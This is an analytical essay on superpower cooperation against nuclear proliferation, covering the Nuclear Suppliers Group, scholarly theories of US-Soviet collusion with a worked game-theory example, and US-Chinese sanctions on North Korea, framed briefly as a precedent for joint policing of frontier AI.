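- Suppliers should show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology at all.

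The guidelines are not a treaty. Each government applies them through its own export licences, and no one can force it to do so.

The suppliers argued most about how far safeguards should reach. Suppose a country imports a reactor and also builds a reprocessing plant of its own. The inspectors' access would depend on which rule the suppliers chose:

| Rule | What the inspectors could check |
|---|---|
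| Project safeguards | The imported reactor and the material it produced |
| "Contamination" | Also the country's own plant, once material from the reactor had passed through it |
| Full-scope safeguards | Every nuclear plant in the country, whether or not it had any connection with the import |

Canada wanted the guidelines to require full-scope safeguards. France refused because this would have imposed the NPT's main inspection duty on countries that had rejected the treaty. Kissinger had included the requirement in his original proposals but would not isolate France over it, so the guidelines required safeguards only on the exports and anything derived from them.

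### Moscow among the strict exporters

The Soviet Union often took a stricter position than America's allies. At the London meetings, Washington worked with Moscow more often than with France, West Germany or Japan, according to Sarah Bidgood, a non-proliferation researcher. In 1977 the Soviet Union and Britain drafted an amendment requiring full-scope safeguards. Most delegations supported it but the French did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), an archive's summary of a British file. West Germany also opposed it. The Carter administration had by then come to favour full-scope safeguards too.

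The two powers also worked together against part of a nuclear sale. In 1975 West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with power reactors and with plants for enrichment and reprocessing. *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (Orlov and Semenov 2021), a collection by Russian specialists, describes what followed, based on a report from Brazil's embassy in Bonn. In 1977 Gromyko instructed the Soviet ambassador in Bonn to tell the West Germans that Moscow shared the American objections, which were to the enrichment and reprocessing plants but not to the reactors. The Soviet press did not mention the approach, because Moscow did not want developing countries to see it as America's accomplice. West Germany still kept the contract.

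The Soviet Union had relatively little to lose from strict export rules. It exported few nuclear goods in 1974, and Western companies were making the sales it wanted to stop. Gromyko apparently also hoped that cooperating over Brazil would improve the prospects for a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. But Moscow had its own reasons to fear more nuclear states, and the American State Department found in 1974 that Soviet policy was at least as strict as American policy on every type of nuclear export.

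### Fourteen years without a full meeting

After September 1977, the suppliers did not meet again as a full group until March 1991. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study based on British archives, attributes the gap mainly to France's refusal of full-scope safeguards and to a change in American priorities. Carter's officials cared most about stopping reprocessing, and hoped that a separate international study of nuclear fuel would win other countries over. France feared that more meetings would anger developing countries. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany wanted to keep meeting.

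Moscow suggested reviving the group again in 1981. This time Washington objected that Third World countries would call a revival discriminatory. The Soviet Union had sided with developing countries against strict safeguards in the 1950s, but it was now more willing than the United States to offend them.

The gap mattered because the trigger list did not cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and Pakistan relied heavily on them. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had acquired centrifuge designs from Urenco, the enrichment company owned by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and they need inverters, electrical devices that supply power at the right frequency. Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, but did not decide to control their export until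 the autumn of 1978. By then, Stewart writes, Pakistan had working centrifuges.

British officials then asked other Western manufacturing countries, one by one, to stop selling inverters to Pakistan. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to make the devices too. Although Moscow was strict about exports, they advised caution about asking for its help, because their main concern in Pakistan was to keep the country from moving closer to Moscow, and they thought the Soviets might exploit the request.

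### Gheorghe's argument about competition

Gheorghe argues that the number of new nuclear states depends largely on whether exporters compete or act together. When there are many sellers, a buyer can make them compete. If it has ten possible suppliers and invites four to bid, it can choose among 210 groups of bidders. The sellers then cut prices, offer better technology and relax their inspection terms. The great powers can prevent this by organising the sellers into a cartel, which is easier when there are fewer great powers and they are less hostile to each other.

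She collected data on who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared the number of suppliers with the number of new nuclear states. Seven of the ten states that built a bomb between 1945 and 2014 did so by 1974, while the market was largely unregulated, and only two between 1975 and 1990. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after the suppliers' group began.

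India is her example of a buyer in an open market. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to provide a reactor. Indian officials then told the Americans about the generous terms the Soviets could offer. India also told Britain that it was negotiating with other governments, and Britain provided the design of a better research reactor than the French had proposed.

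South Korea started later and failed. It began looking for a way to build a bomb in 1969, after President Nixon told America's Asian allies to do more for their own defence. It wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States persuaded France to withdraw if compensated, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Washington also threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold to South Korea. The South Koreans began to give way in January 1976.

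Romania, a Soviet ally with an independent foreign policy, bargained with both blocs. Its prime minister told Soviet leaders in 1967 that his country was not planning nuclear weapons because it could not build them, and added, "If it could, it probably would." That December Moscow offered a power reactor on condition that Romania return the spent fuel and the plutonium in it. Romania turned instead to Canada, whose reactor company put together such a generous package that its own director general asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 Romania also bought French "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, and used them to extract plutonium within about seven years. It gave up its nuclear weapons ambitions after its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in 1989.

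The cases support the first half of the argument better than the second. India clearly benefited from competition among sellers. But the pressure on South Korea came from the United States and two of its allies, mostly before the group completed its guidelines. Gheorghe's account gives the Soviet Union no part in it. Romania bought its hot cells from a member of the group more than two years after the guidelines. The group then held no full meetings for the rest of the period in which Gheorghe considers it highly effective.

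The two new nuclear states of 1975–1990 were South Africa and Pakistan. South Africa developed its own enrichment method, and Pakistan bought parts that the trigger list did not cover. This suggests that the rules usefully made it harder to buy a complete plant but left other routes open. How much the group contributed cannot be determined from the totals, because the NPT, which had come into force only a few years before the group formed, was also discouraging countries from building a bomb.

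### Talks that survived Afghanistan

The two governments had consulted often about the IAEA before 1974. Bidgood reports that during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior officials also held talks on proliferation every six months. These talks continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Gromyko reportedly told colleagues in the early 1980s that non-proliferation was the only "silk thread" still connecting the superpowers. This was an exaggeration, since they were also negotiating about nuclear missiles.

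Two State Department cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* file on the Soviet Union describe what American officials wanted to discuss. At a meeting in Vienna in February 1981, Soviet officials made detailed proposals for bringing more countries into the NPT, controlling nuclear exports and strengthening the IAEA. They later complained that Washington was slow to reply. The first cable, of December 1981, told the American ambassador to raise the subject with Gromyko. It noted that both governments wanted better inspections and resisted developing countries' demands for the IAEA to put technical aid ahead of safeguards.

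The second cable, of October 1982, proposed two or three days of talks in Washington that December, with an agenda that named no countries. Each side would explain its policy to the whole meeting. One working group would then discuss safeguards, plutonium storage and guarantees of nuclear fuel supply, while another discussed the trigger list and dual-use goods.

The two governments disagreed about particular countries. The Americans wanted Moscow to take back used reactor fuel from Libya, which they believed was seeking a bomb even though it belonged to the NPT. They also wanted more Soviet pressure on India, and on Cuba to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America. They expected Moscow to bring up Israel, Pakistan and South Africa in response. If Moscow did, the ambassador was to say that the United States was trying to extend safeguards in those countries and was not supplying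 them with nuclear goods. Neither reply would have committed Washington to risking its wider relations with Israel or Pakistan.

### Israel, Pakistan and the shift to preventing tests

Israel had probably built its first bombs by 1967, using plutonium from a reactor France had helped it build. Most historians believe that Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, reached a private understanding in September 1969. Under it, Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. Kissinger accepted the Israeli programme but tried to stop Pakistan's a few years later.

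Pakistan's leaders had wanted a bomb since their defeat by India in 1971, and India's test gave them another reason. The United States helped persuade France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant, and in April 1979 it cut off most aid because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

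Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015), use declassified documents to argue that the United States did not simply give up in such cases. As Maddux and Macdonald summarise their findings on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, American officials first tried to prevent each country from developing nuclear weapons. When that failed, they pressed it to keep them hidden and not to test or use them. The second aim was worth pursuing because an open test can push a neighbour into testing too, and makes a programme much harder for other governments to ignore.

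The outcomes broadly fit this account. None of the three openly tested a weapon before 1991, and Pakistan did so only in 1998, after India had tested that year. But all three had their own reasons for secrecy, so it is hard to tell how much difference American pressure made. The historian Hal Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate Washington's continued opposition to the Pakistani programme, and Brown's remark supports him. In 1984 Reagan warned Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, far below weapons grade, but the aid continued after Pakistan exceeded that limit.

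### India, Libya and North Korea

The Soviet Union treated India much as the United States treated Pakistan. It wanted India's friendship against China, and had lobbied hard but unsuccessfully for India to join the NPT. According to Hungarian diplomats, Moscow knew of India's 1974 nuclear test in advance and pressed India strongly not to carry it out, but American officials found no evidence that Moscow had been told. After the test, the Soviet government avoided criticising India. It had long maintained that a nuclear explosive could be peaceful if its owner said so, whereas the Americans saw no real difference between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a bomb.

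Moscow insisted on strict safeguards for its nuclear sales to India but was less willing to use its political influence there, as the Americans complained in 1981. The superpowers also differed at the United Nations, where Pakistan regularly proposed a nuclear-free zone in South Asia. From 1977 the United States voted in favour, while the Soviet Union abstained until it collapsed. By 1987 a Soviet diplomat in Delhi was telling his East European colleagues that India was almost certain to become a nuclear power, and that this would damage the whole effort against proliferation.

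Moscow was firmer with North Korea, which wanted Soviet power reactors. The Soviet Union made NPT membership a condition of supplying them, and North Korea joined in December 1985, but the reactors never arrived. North Korea missed the usual 18-month deadline for a safeguards agreement and did not sign one until January 1992. In the meantime, it started up its own reactor at Yongbyon, which was well suited to making plutonium.

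### When a patron acts against its client

Both superpowers found it easier to restrict what they sold than to punish a friendly government for what it did by itself. A condition on a reactor sale affects only that sale, and the client can see it as part of a bargain, whereas cutting off arms or aid puts the whole relationship at risk. This helps explain why Moscow could ask North Korea to sign a treaty and demand safeguards from India, but would not openly oppose India's programme.

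Influence over a client was not enough by itself to stop a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was a major supplier of aid and arms to Pakistan in the 1980s and could have threatened to cut them off. It had made that kind of threat to South Korea, which depended on American troops and had no other protector. But Washington feared losing its access to Afghanistan through Pakistan more than a Pakistani bomb.

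Pakistan gives the best evidence for this, because the patron and the weapons programme stayed the same while American needs changed. The United States cut aid in 1979, restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and cut it again in October 1990, the year after Soviet troops left. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush declined. The need for Pakistani help was not the only thing that had changed, because Pakistan's programme had also advanced. But American officials had known for years how close Pakistan was to a bomb.

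Pressure on a client could also backfire if the client came to doubt its patron's protection. South Korea had begun seeking a bomb when American troops started to leave. In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told North Korea that Moscow was about to recognise South Korea. The North Koreans replied that they would then have to provide for themselves the weapons they had relied on the alliance to supply.

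## Scholarly explanations of why the rivals cooperated

Scholars disagree about why the two rivals cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though each was reluctant to punish a country that was useful against the other. Some think the superpowers were reacting to the trouble that nuclear-armed allies had caused them. Others put more weight on the danger of war between the two, or on American determination to keep the bomb from everyone else.

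### Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) offer the most complete explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who reviewed the article in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald, explains that they write of "collusion" rather than cooperation because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other states bear the burden.

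The players are the two superpowers and all other states. Most of these other states would rather do without the bomb than live in a world full of nuclear powers, so they will comply with a ban if they expect their neighbours to comply too. A few "spoilers" want the bomb whatever the wider consequences. Each superpower can help coerce the spoilers, leave them alone, or help a client get a weapon.

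The theory combines two older views of the NPT. One is the "grand bargain" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) argues that nobody could force either group to give up its weapons or its right to build them, so the rules had to meet the main interests of both. But the bargain does not explain why a spoiler would agree. Vaynman also doubts that the treaty's rewards were large enough. In her contribution to Gavin and colleagues, she draws on Dane Swango's research to point out that civil nuclear technology appealed most to states that lacked it, which were not the states Washington feared. The United States could also give the same help to countries outside the treaty.

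In the "cartel" view, the nuclear states imposed the rules on everyone else through threats and bribes. Vaynman counts Verdier's theory of selective side deals as a version of this view. The difficulty with it is that two governments lack the resources to coerce more than a hundred others.

Coe and Vaynman argue that willing compliance and coercion depend on each other. A state with a dangerous neighbour can risk giving up the bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop the neighbour from building one. Since most states then comply, the superpowers have only a few spoilers to coerce, and they are willing to make that effort. If they stopped, some of the willing states would start to worry about their neighbours and might begin programmes of their own.

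The superpowers have to act together partly to share the burden. Each must also be sure that the other will not exploit its efforts, for instance by befriending a country that the first is punishing. Roehrlich reports Coe and Vaynman's view that the superpowers could have promoted a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Gibbons (2021) notes that Ireland and others were calling for one in the 1950s, well before the superpowers decided that widespread proliferation was too risky.

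### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why rivals might cooperate and what could stop them. Suppose that ending one country's weapons programme is worth 6 to each superpower. The burden of coercing the country is 8 for one power acting alone, or 4 each if they share the work.

Acting alone then yields 6 − 8 = −2, so neither power will act alone. Acting together yields 6 − 4 = 2 for each. But a power that promises to help and then courts the target, perhaps by selling it arms, gains 3. Its partner loses 4 because it has done its share and got nothing in return. In a single case, each power therefore does better by breaking its promise than by keeping it, and a partner that expects this will not start.

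Cooperation can survive if the powers expect to face many such cases. Let *d* be the value that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that *d* = 0.5 means it cares half as much about the next round. Cooperating every time is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² and so on, which adds up to 2 / (1 − *d*). If betrayal ends all cooperation, breaking ranks is worth 3 once and nothing afterwards. The powers keep cooperating if

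2 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which means *d* ≥ 1/3

A government that values the next round at a third or more of the present one will therefore keep its promise. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Lowest value of *d* that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 1/3 |
| The partner has only an even chance of noticing a betrayal | 1/2 |
| The powers resume cooperation after missing one round | 1/2 |
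| Courting the target gains 5 instead of 3 | 3/5 |

The last row resembles Pakistan's position after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The row on detection also suggests why regular consultations could help, because each side could ask what the other was selling.

Patience does not help if the powers disagree about whether they want to stop the programme. Suppose that destroying China's nuclear sites in 1969 was worth 6 to Moscow and 3 to Washington, at a total cost of 8. If they had split the cost equally, Washington would have lost 1. Moscow could still have offered to bear more than half, since the combined gain of 9 exceeds the cost. But if Washington gained nothing from the attack because it wanted China as a counterweight, the total gain would have been 6, and no division of the cost would have satisfied both.

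Coe and Vaynman's later paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), applies similar reasoning about the future to arms control between two rivals. Its appendix shows that a deal lasts only if the temptation to arm in secret is smaller than the expected loss of future benefits from being caught. Inspections make discovery more likely, but they can also weaken the inspected state by revealing information useful to an enemy in a war. This may be one reason the superpowers found it easier to agree on inspecting other countries than on inspecting each other, since IAEA inspectors in Sweden or Japan revealed nothing about American or Soviet missiles.

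### How many hold-outs the powers can afford

The same example shows why the superpowers need most states to comply willingly. Suppose each power will spend at most 12 on coercion at any one time. If each joint effort takes 4 from each power, they can coerce only three countries at once.

Suppose the superpowers can coerce only three countries. If there are only three hold-outs, each can be certain that it will be coerced, and may give in first. If there are twelve, each faces only a one-in-four chance, so the threat is much weaker. Nine countries can then continue their programmes, which gives their neighbours a reason to start their own. The same two powers with the same resources could therefore face very few nuclear programmes or a great many, depending on what other states expect.

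Some evidence suggests that states do watch each other in this way. Kaplow (2014) argues that a treaty's record affects whether members obey it in future, at least where each will comply only if others do. Data on violations of the non-proliferation rules strongly support this. This effect could also help to explain why nearly every state belongs to the NPT and most members comply, even though it lacks many features of effective international institutions and analysts have repeatedly warned that it was about to collapse. Kaplow (2022) takes up this puzzle in *Signing Away the Bomb*.

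These findings are better evidence that the majority was willing than that superpower coercion made it willing. A government might be reassured by other members' good behaviour without attributing that behaviour to the superpowers.

### What the data can establish

Coe and Vaynman use documents to trace superpower collusion in negotiating and enforcing the NPT. They also compile a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and find that it supports their predictions. According to the reviews published with Maddux and Macdonald, the superpowers colluded by pressuring other states to accept the treaty, responding to suspicious nuclear activity, and refraining from helping or reassuring countries that wanted a bomb.

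Such reactions are good evidence that the superpowers wanted similar things, but weaker evidence that each acted because it could rely on the other. Moscow had no reason to help South Africa build a bomb in 1977, whatever Washington did. A superpower's pressure on its own friends is stronger evidence of such reliance, because the superpower would have avoided applying it if it expected its rival to take advantage.

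The theory also implies that the non-proliferation rules have substantially reduced the number of nuclear states, contrary to the findings of earlier studies. This disagreement may partly reflect which states are compared. If the superpowers coerce states both inside and outside the treaty, comparing members with non-members could miss much of the effect.

The example assumed that coercion always works, which is doubtful. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) compared policies towards countries with weapons programmes between 1945 and 2012, including sanctions, threats of force, defence agreements and nuclear cooperation. Lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective at getting countries to cut back their programmes, while coercion was the riskiest policy. Governments may use coercion mostly against the most determined countries, which would make it look less effective than it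 is. The chance of failure still matters, because with a gain of 6 and a share of the burden of 4, joint coercion has to succeed more than two times in three to be worth trying.

### Nuti on parity and West Germany

Leopoldo Nuti agrees that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the wording of the treaty's first article, on transferring nuclear weapons. But in his review he rejects the claim that the main reason was trouble from France and China, which Coe and Vaynman call "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies". He thinks a change in the balance of power between the superpowers mattered more.

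In the 1950s, he argues, the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk because the Soviet Union could do it little harm. The sharing strengthened NATO, although a congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak. As the Soviet Union approached strategic parity, or a comparable ability to destroy its opponent, an ally's mistake could lead to the destruction of American cities. The Berlin and Cuban crises of the early 1960s made this danger clear. Washington then needed tighter control over nuclear weapons and a more stable relationship with Moscow, and non-proliferation served both purposes.

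Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, suggested that the United States should instead encourage its European allies to build their own bombs, so that Moscow would remain under pressure. American leaders thought this too risky.

When Kennedy approached Khrushchev about China in 1963, the United States still had far more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, so "parity" does not quite describe the early part of this period. But a few Soviet weapons would probably have got through, and that vulnerability is enough for Nuti's argument.

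The order of events also supports his account of how the cooperation began over Coe and Vaynman's, because France and China had both fallen out with their patrons before they tested a bomb. The superpowers could still have learned from the tests that an independent ally becomes harder to manage once it has a bomb, which is a more modest version of Coe and Vaynman's claim.

Nuti says Moscow's main worry was always Germany. He cites the historian Balázs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had said frankly that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat said that a bomb in India, Pakistan or another neutral country would not cause serious international tension, but that a West German one could start a third world war.

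Nuti also criticises Coe and Vaynman's model for dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, which leaves out countries that stop just short of a weapon, and for treating different decades alike. Treating decades alike makes it hard to explain why a superpower opposed a programme at one time and tolerated it later. In the worked example, a change in the value of courting the target would explain such a reversal, but this explanation is useful only if scholars can measure the change independently of the reversal.

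### Gavin on American inhibition

Francis Gavin starts from American policy rather than the superpower rivalry. Historians usually say that American foreign policy after 1945 had two main aims, containing the communist states and spreading liberal capitalism. Gavin adds "inhibition", the effort to keep other states from acquiring independent nuclear forces, and to reverse or limit the consequences when that failed. As Maddux, Macdonald and the other reviewers describe his thesis, the United States applied this policy to both friends and enemies through treaties, coercion and promises of protection, and was sometimes willing to work with the Soviet Union for the same purpose. Gavin thinks the United States acted mainly in its own interest and that any benefit to global security was a welcome by-product.

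The thesis helps to explain two otherwise puzzling policies. The United States kept its alliances after the Soviet Union, their original enemy, collapsed. It also kept seeking nuclear superiority when the superpowers could already destroy each other. Both policies make more sense if American protection was meant to persuade allies that they did not need their own bombs. A country needs unusually strong forces to make a promise to fight a nuclear war for someone else believable.

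Some early evidence also supports Gavin's view. In 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, argued that the priority should be to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes. But the United States was then spreading research reactors through Atoms for Peace. Roehrlich notes that Johnson administration officials later left out Atoms for Peace when they claimed that every American government since the war had tried to stop the spread of the bomb.

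Macdonald's criticism is harder to answer. Gavin counts civil nuclear aid, American warheads on allied territory and even the planned Multilateral Force as possible tools of inhibition. If giving allies some access to nuclear weapons and refusing it can both serve the same aim, it is not obvious what evidence would count against his thesis. Gavin needs documents showing why officials chose each policy, and he acknowledges that some of these connections take more research to establish.

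Other historians put containment first. According to the Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies*, Jeffrey Taliaferro studied American policy towards the nuclear ambitions of Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush. He found that each administration's ultimate goal was to contain Soviet influence. American policy on Pakistan in the 1980s fits his account better than Gavin's.

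### West Germany's signature and India's test

West Germany's acceptance of the NPT was one of the superpowers' clearest successes, and all three explanations can account for part of it. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Moscow did not publicly contest Washington's private assurances to Bonn because a dispute could have deprived both superpowers of the treaty. Washington's pressure on its ally also fits their idea of coercing a reluctant state. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's record between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee may not be enough to restrain a client, and that the patron may also need to threaten abandonment.

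Unlike in the example, however, the superpowers did not share the work equally. Washington dealt with the Germans, while Moscow contributed mainly by keeping quiet at the right moments. Nuti better explains why Moscow wanted the result so badly. Gavin's thesis fits the American pressure of 1967, but not the years before it, when Washington had put the Multilateral Force ahead of a treaty. Gavin accepts that inhibition became much more important in the mid-1960s, because of China's bomb and West Germany's interest in one. That makes inhibition a long-standing American aim whose priority rose and fell.

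Moscow did not always cooperate, and it declined to criticise India's nuclear test of May 1974. According to Szalontai, this was because West Germany was by then committed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. In 1967 and 1968, India's criticism of the treaty had irritated Moscow, which feared that it would encourage West German opposition. After 1979 Moscow was even willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Nuti concludes that both superpowers gave up non-proliferation when they had more urgent needs.

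He explains the silence over India better than Coe and Vaynman do. By their definition India was a hold-out, so their theory predicts that Moscow would have joined Washington in pressuring it. They can reply that the theory only requires the superpowers to coerce most hold-outs, and that Moscow still demanded safeguards on its nuclear sales to India. But allowing such exceptions makes the theory less useful for predicting what a superpower will do about a particular client.

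Later events fit Nuti's explanation less well. If fear of West Germany had been Moscow's only strong motive, Soviet interest should have faded after 1975. Instead, the Soviet Union remained one of the strictest nuclear exporters, reported South Africa's test site and made North Korea join the NPT. Gavin's thesis is about American policy, so he can explain why Washington welcomed Soviet help but has little to say about Moscow's own reasons for giving it.

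### More than two powers

Macdonald asks whether Coe and Vaynman's argument applies outside a world of two superpowers. She wonders whether the United States could bear the burden of enforcing non-proliferation alone after the Cold War, and whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with it as the Soviet Union did. A similar question applies to Colgan and Miller's idea of rival hierarchies, developed to explain the sharing of nuclear technology, because it too depends on leading states that compete for followers.

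At the NPT's 1995 conference, the United States, by then the only superpower, won an indefinite and unconditional extension of the treaty. *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on the conference, describes this as a feat beyond the superpowers' combined diplomatic power during the Cold War. But the extension did not address enforcement. The states that most wanted the bomb could vote for the extension and cheat, or stay outside the treaty.

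Adding a third power to the worked example makes cooperation more rewarding for each power but less likely to hold. If three powers split the cost of 8, each bears about 2.7 and comes out 3.3 ahead. Courting the target would gain it only 3, so each power would do better by cooperating even in a single case. But the target now has three possible protectors. Suppose each power has a one-in-five chance of needing the target's friendship too much to take part. Two powers would then stay united in 64 per cent of cases, and three in only 51 per cent. Gheorghe, who studied the market for nuclear technology, likewise expects exporters to find it harder to restrain sales when there are more great powers.

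Research since 2021 has become more pessimistic about the will to cooperate. Bell and colleagues (2023) agree with Gavin that non-proliferation has been central to American strategy since the nuclear age began, but argue that every factor behind its success is declining. They expect the United States to find it harder to make and keep agreements with countries that want a bomb, and to have to offer more for each agreement.

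American commitment is also in doubt. Some American strategists now advocate "friendly proliferation", which means accepting nuclear-armed allies. Dalton (2026) replies that its supporters rarely deal seriously with the dangers of a more nuclear world, and calls it wishful thinking to expect the bomb to solve a country's security problems. The debate matters most in East Asia. According to Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), South Korea has usually been the main concern there, but Japan's non-nuclear status can no longer be taken for granted either. Japan has three nuclear-armed neighbours that are expanding their arsenals, and any upheaval in American strategy would worry it greatly. If Washington let its allies build bombs, it would abandon its policy of inhibition, and Moscow and Beijing would have little reason to restrain their own friends.

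Relations among the great powers have worsened too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists American and Russian cooperation against proliferation among the possible casualties of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That cooperation had outlasted the Cold War and several later crises, so hostility alone is not enough to end it. Petrovics (2026) argues that Russia and China once supported sanctions against proliferators but now obstruct them, and expects the whole non-proliferation effort to stall without leadership from Washington, Moscow and Beijing.

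## The United States and China on North Korea and Iran, 1992–2026

Any joint effort to police frontier AI would depend on the United States and China, which have some experience of joint enforcement. Between 2006 and 2017 they voted for more than a dozen rounds of United Nations sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes. In September 2026 China vetoed an American proposal to keep monitoring the sanctions on Iran.

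### China joins the treaty

China joined the NPT in March 1992, about 25 years after dismissing a draft of it as a hoax. It joined as a nuclear state and so kept its weapons, but it now had to require safeguards on its nuclear exports. American officials believed that China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the early 1980s, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for its centrifuges. Under threat of American sanctions, Beijing promised in May 1996 not to help any nuclear plant that lacked safeguards.

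In October 1997, China dropped plans to build Iran a plant to make the uranium gas used in centrifuges, and promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with the country. In return, President Bill Clinton allowed American companies to sell power reactors to China. Beijing was less accommodating over Pakistan, which it valued as a counterweight to India. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

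### The Six-Party Talks

North Korea had joined the NPT under Soviet pressure in 1985. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave, after IAEA inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. China abstained when the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and the United States then did most of the negotiating. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in January 2003 North Korea declared that it had left the treaty.

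President George W. Bush did not want another bilateral deal with North Korea, and China supplied most of North Korea's oil. Chinese leaders had their own reason to get involved, since the United States had just invaded Iraq and might attack North Korea next. In August 2003 they brought the United States, both Koreas, Japan and Russia to Beijing for the first round of the Six-Party Talks.

In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and return to the NPT. The other countries in the talks offered energy aid, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. But days earlier the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau, a Chinese territory, of laundering North Korean money, and about $25 million was soon frozen there. North Korea stayed away from the talks because of the freeze and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. China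 called the test "brazen" and voted for sanctions five days later.

The talks then recovered for a time. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon in exchange for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil, and up to 950,000 more if it disabled its plants and declared all its nuclear activities. It shut the reactor that July and blew up the cooling tower a year later, but the negotiators could not agree on how inspectors would check the declaration. In April 2009, after the Security Council criticised a rocket launch, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors.

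### Eleven years of sanctions on North Korea

China and the United States negotiated most of the sanctions between themselves before the rest of the Council saw a draft. The table lists the main rounds, all of which passed unanimously.

| Date | After | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Ban on supplying heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
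| June 2009 | Second test | Ban on almost all arms trade, and a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| March 2013 | Third test | Limits on banking and cash transfers, and inspection of suspicious cargo |
| March 2016 | Fourth test | Ban on North Korean coal and iron exports, except for "livelihood purposes" |
| November 2016 | Fifth test | Coal exports capped at 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower |
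| August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports, and a cap on refined oil imports of 2 million barrels a year |
| December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels, crude oil capped at 4 million, ban on importing machinery and metals, and North Korean workers abroad to go home within two years |

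China accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's foreign trade, so these measures depended largely on Chinese customs officers, who made little use of their powers in 2016. The livelihood exemption was so loose that China's coal imports from North Korea rose that year, to about 22 million tonnes. The November cap allowed only a third of that, and in February 2017 Beijing suspended coal imports from North Korea for the rest of the year. In 2018, with the later bans in force, China's total imports from North Korea fell by 88 per cent, according to Chinese customs figures.

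The UN experts later reported that ships were evading the sanctions by smuggling coal into Chinese waters and transferring refined oil at sea. But few patrons have put so much economic pressure on a client over a nuclear programme, and China had a defence treaty with North Korea. The sanctions are therefore better evidence of collusion than Soviet pressure on South Africa in 1977.

### Why Beijing limited its pressure

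China never seriously cut its crude oil supply to North Korea. The cap of December 2017 was close to what it was already sending through a pipeline under the border river, and a real cut might have brought down the North Korean economy. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026), a Quincy Institute brief, says that Beijing resisted pressure that could destabilise the government and send refugees across the border. A collapse could also have led to a united Korea allied with the United States, perhaps with American troops on China's border. Chinese leaders disliked the North Korean bomb but feared these outcomes more, much as American officials in the 1980s put access to Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme.

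Beijing also wanted sanctions to lead to negotiations, and in 2018 they seemed to do so. In March President Donald Trump agreed to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Within weeks Kim made his first visit to China. Chinese leaders had good reason to court him because they risked being left out of a deal about a neighbouring country. According to Petrovics, China began calling for sanctions relief that year. Trump and Kim failed to reach a deal in Hanoi in February 2019, but Beijing did not resume its support for new sanctions.

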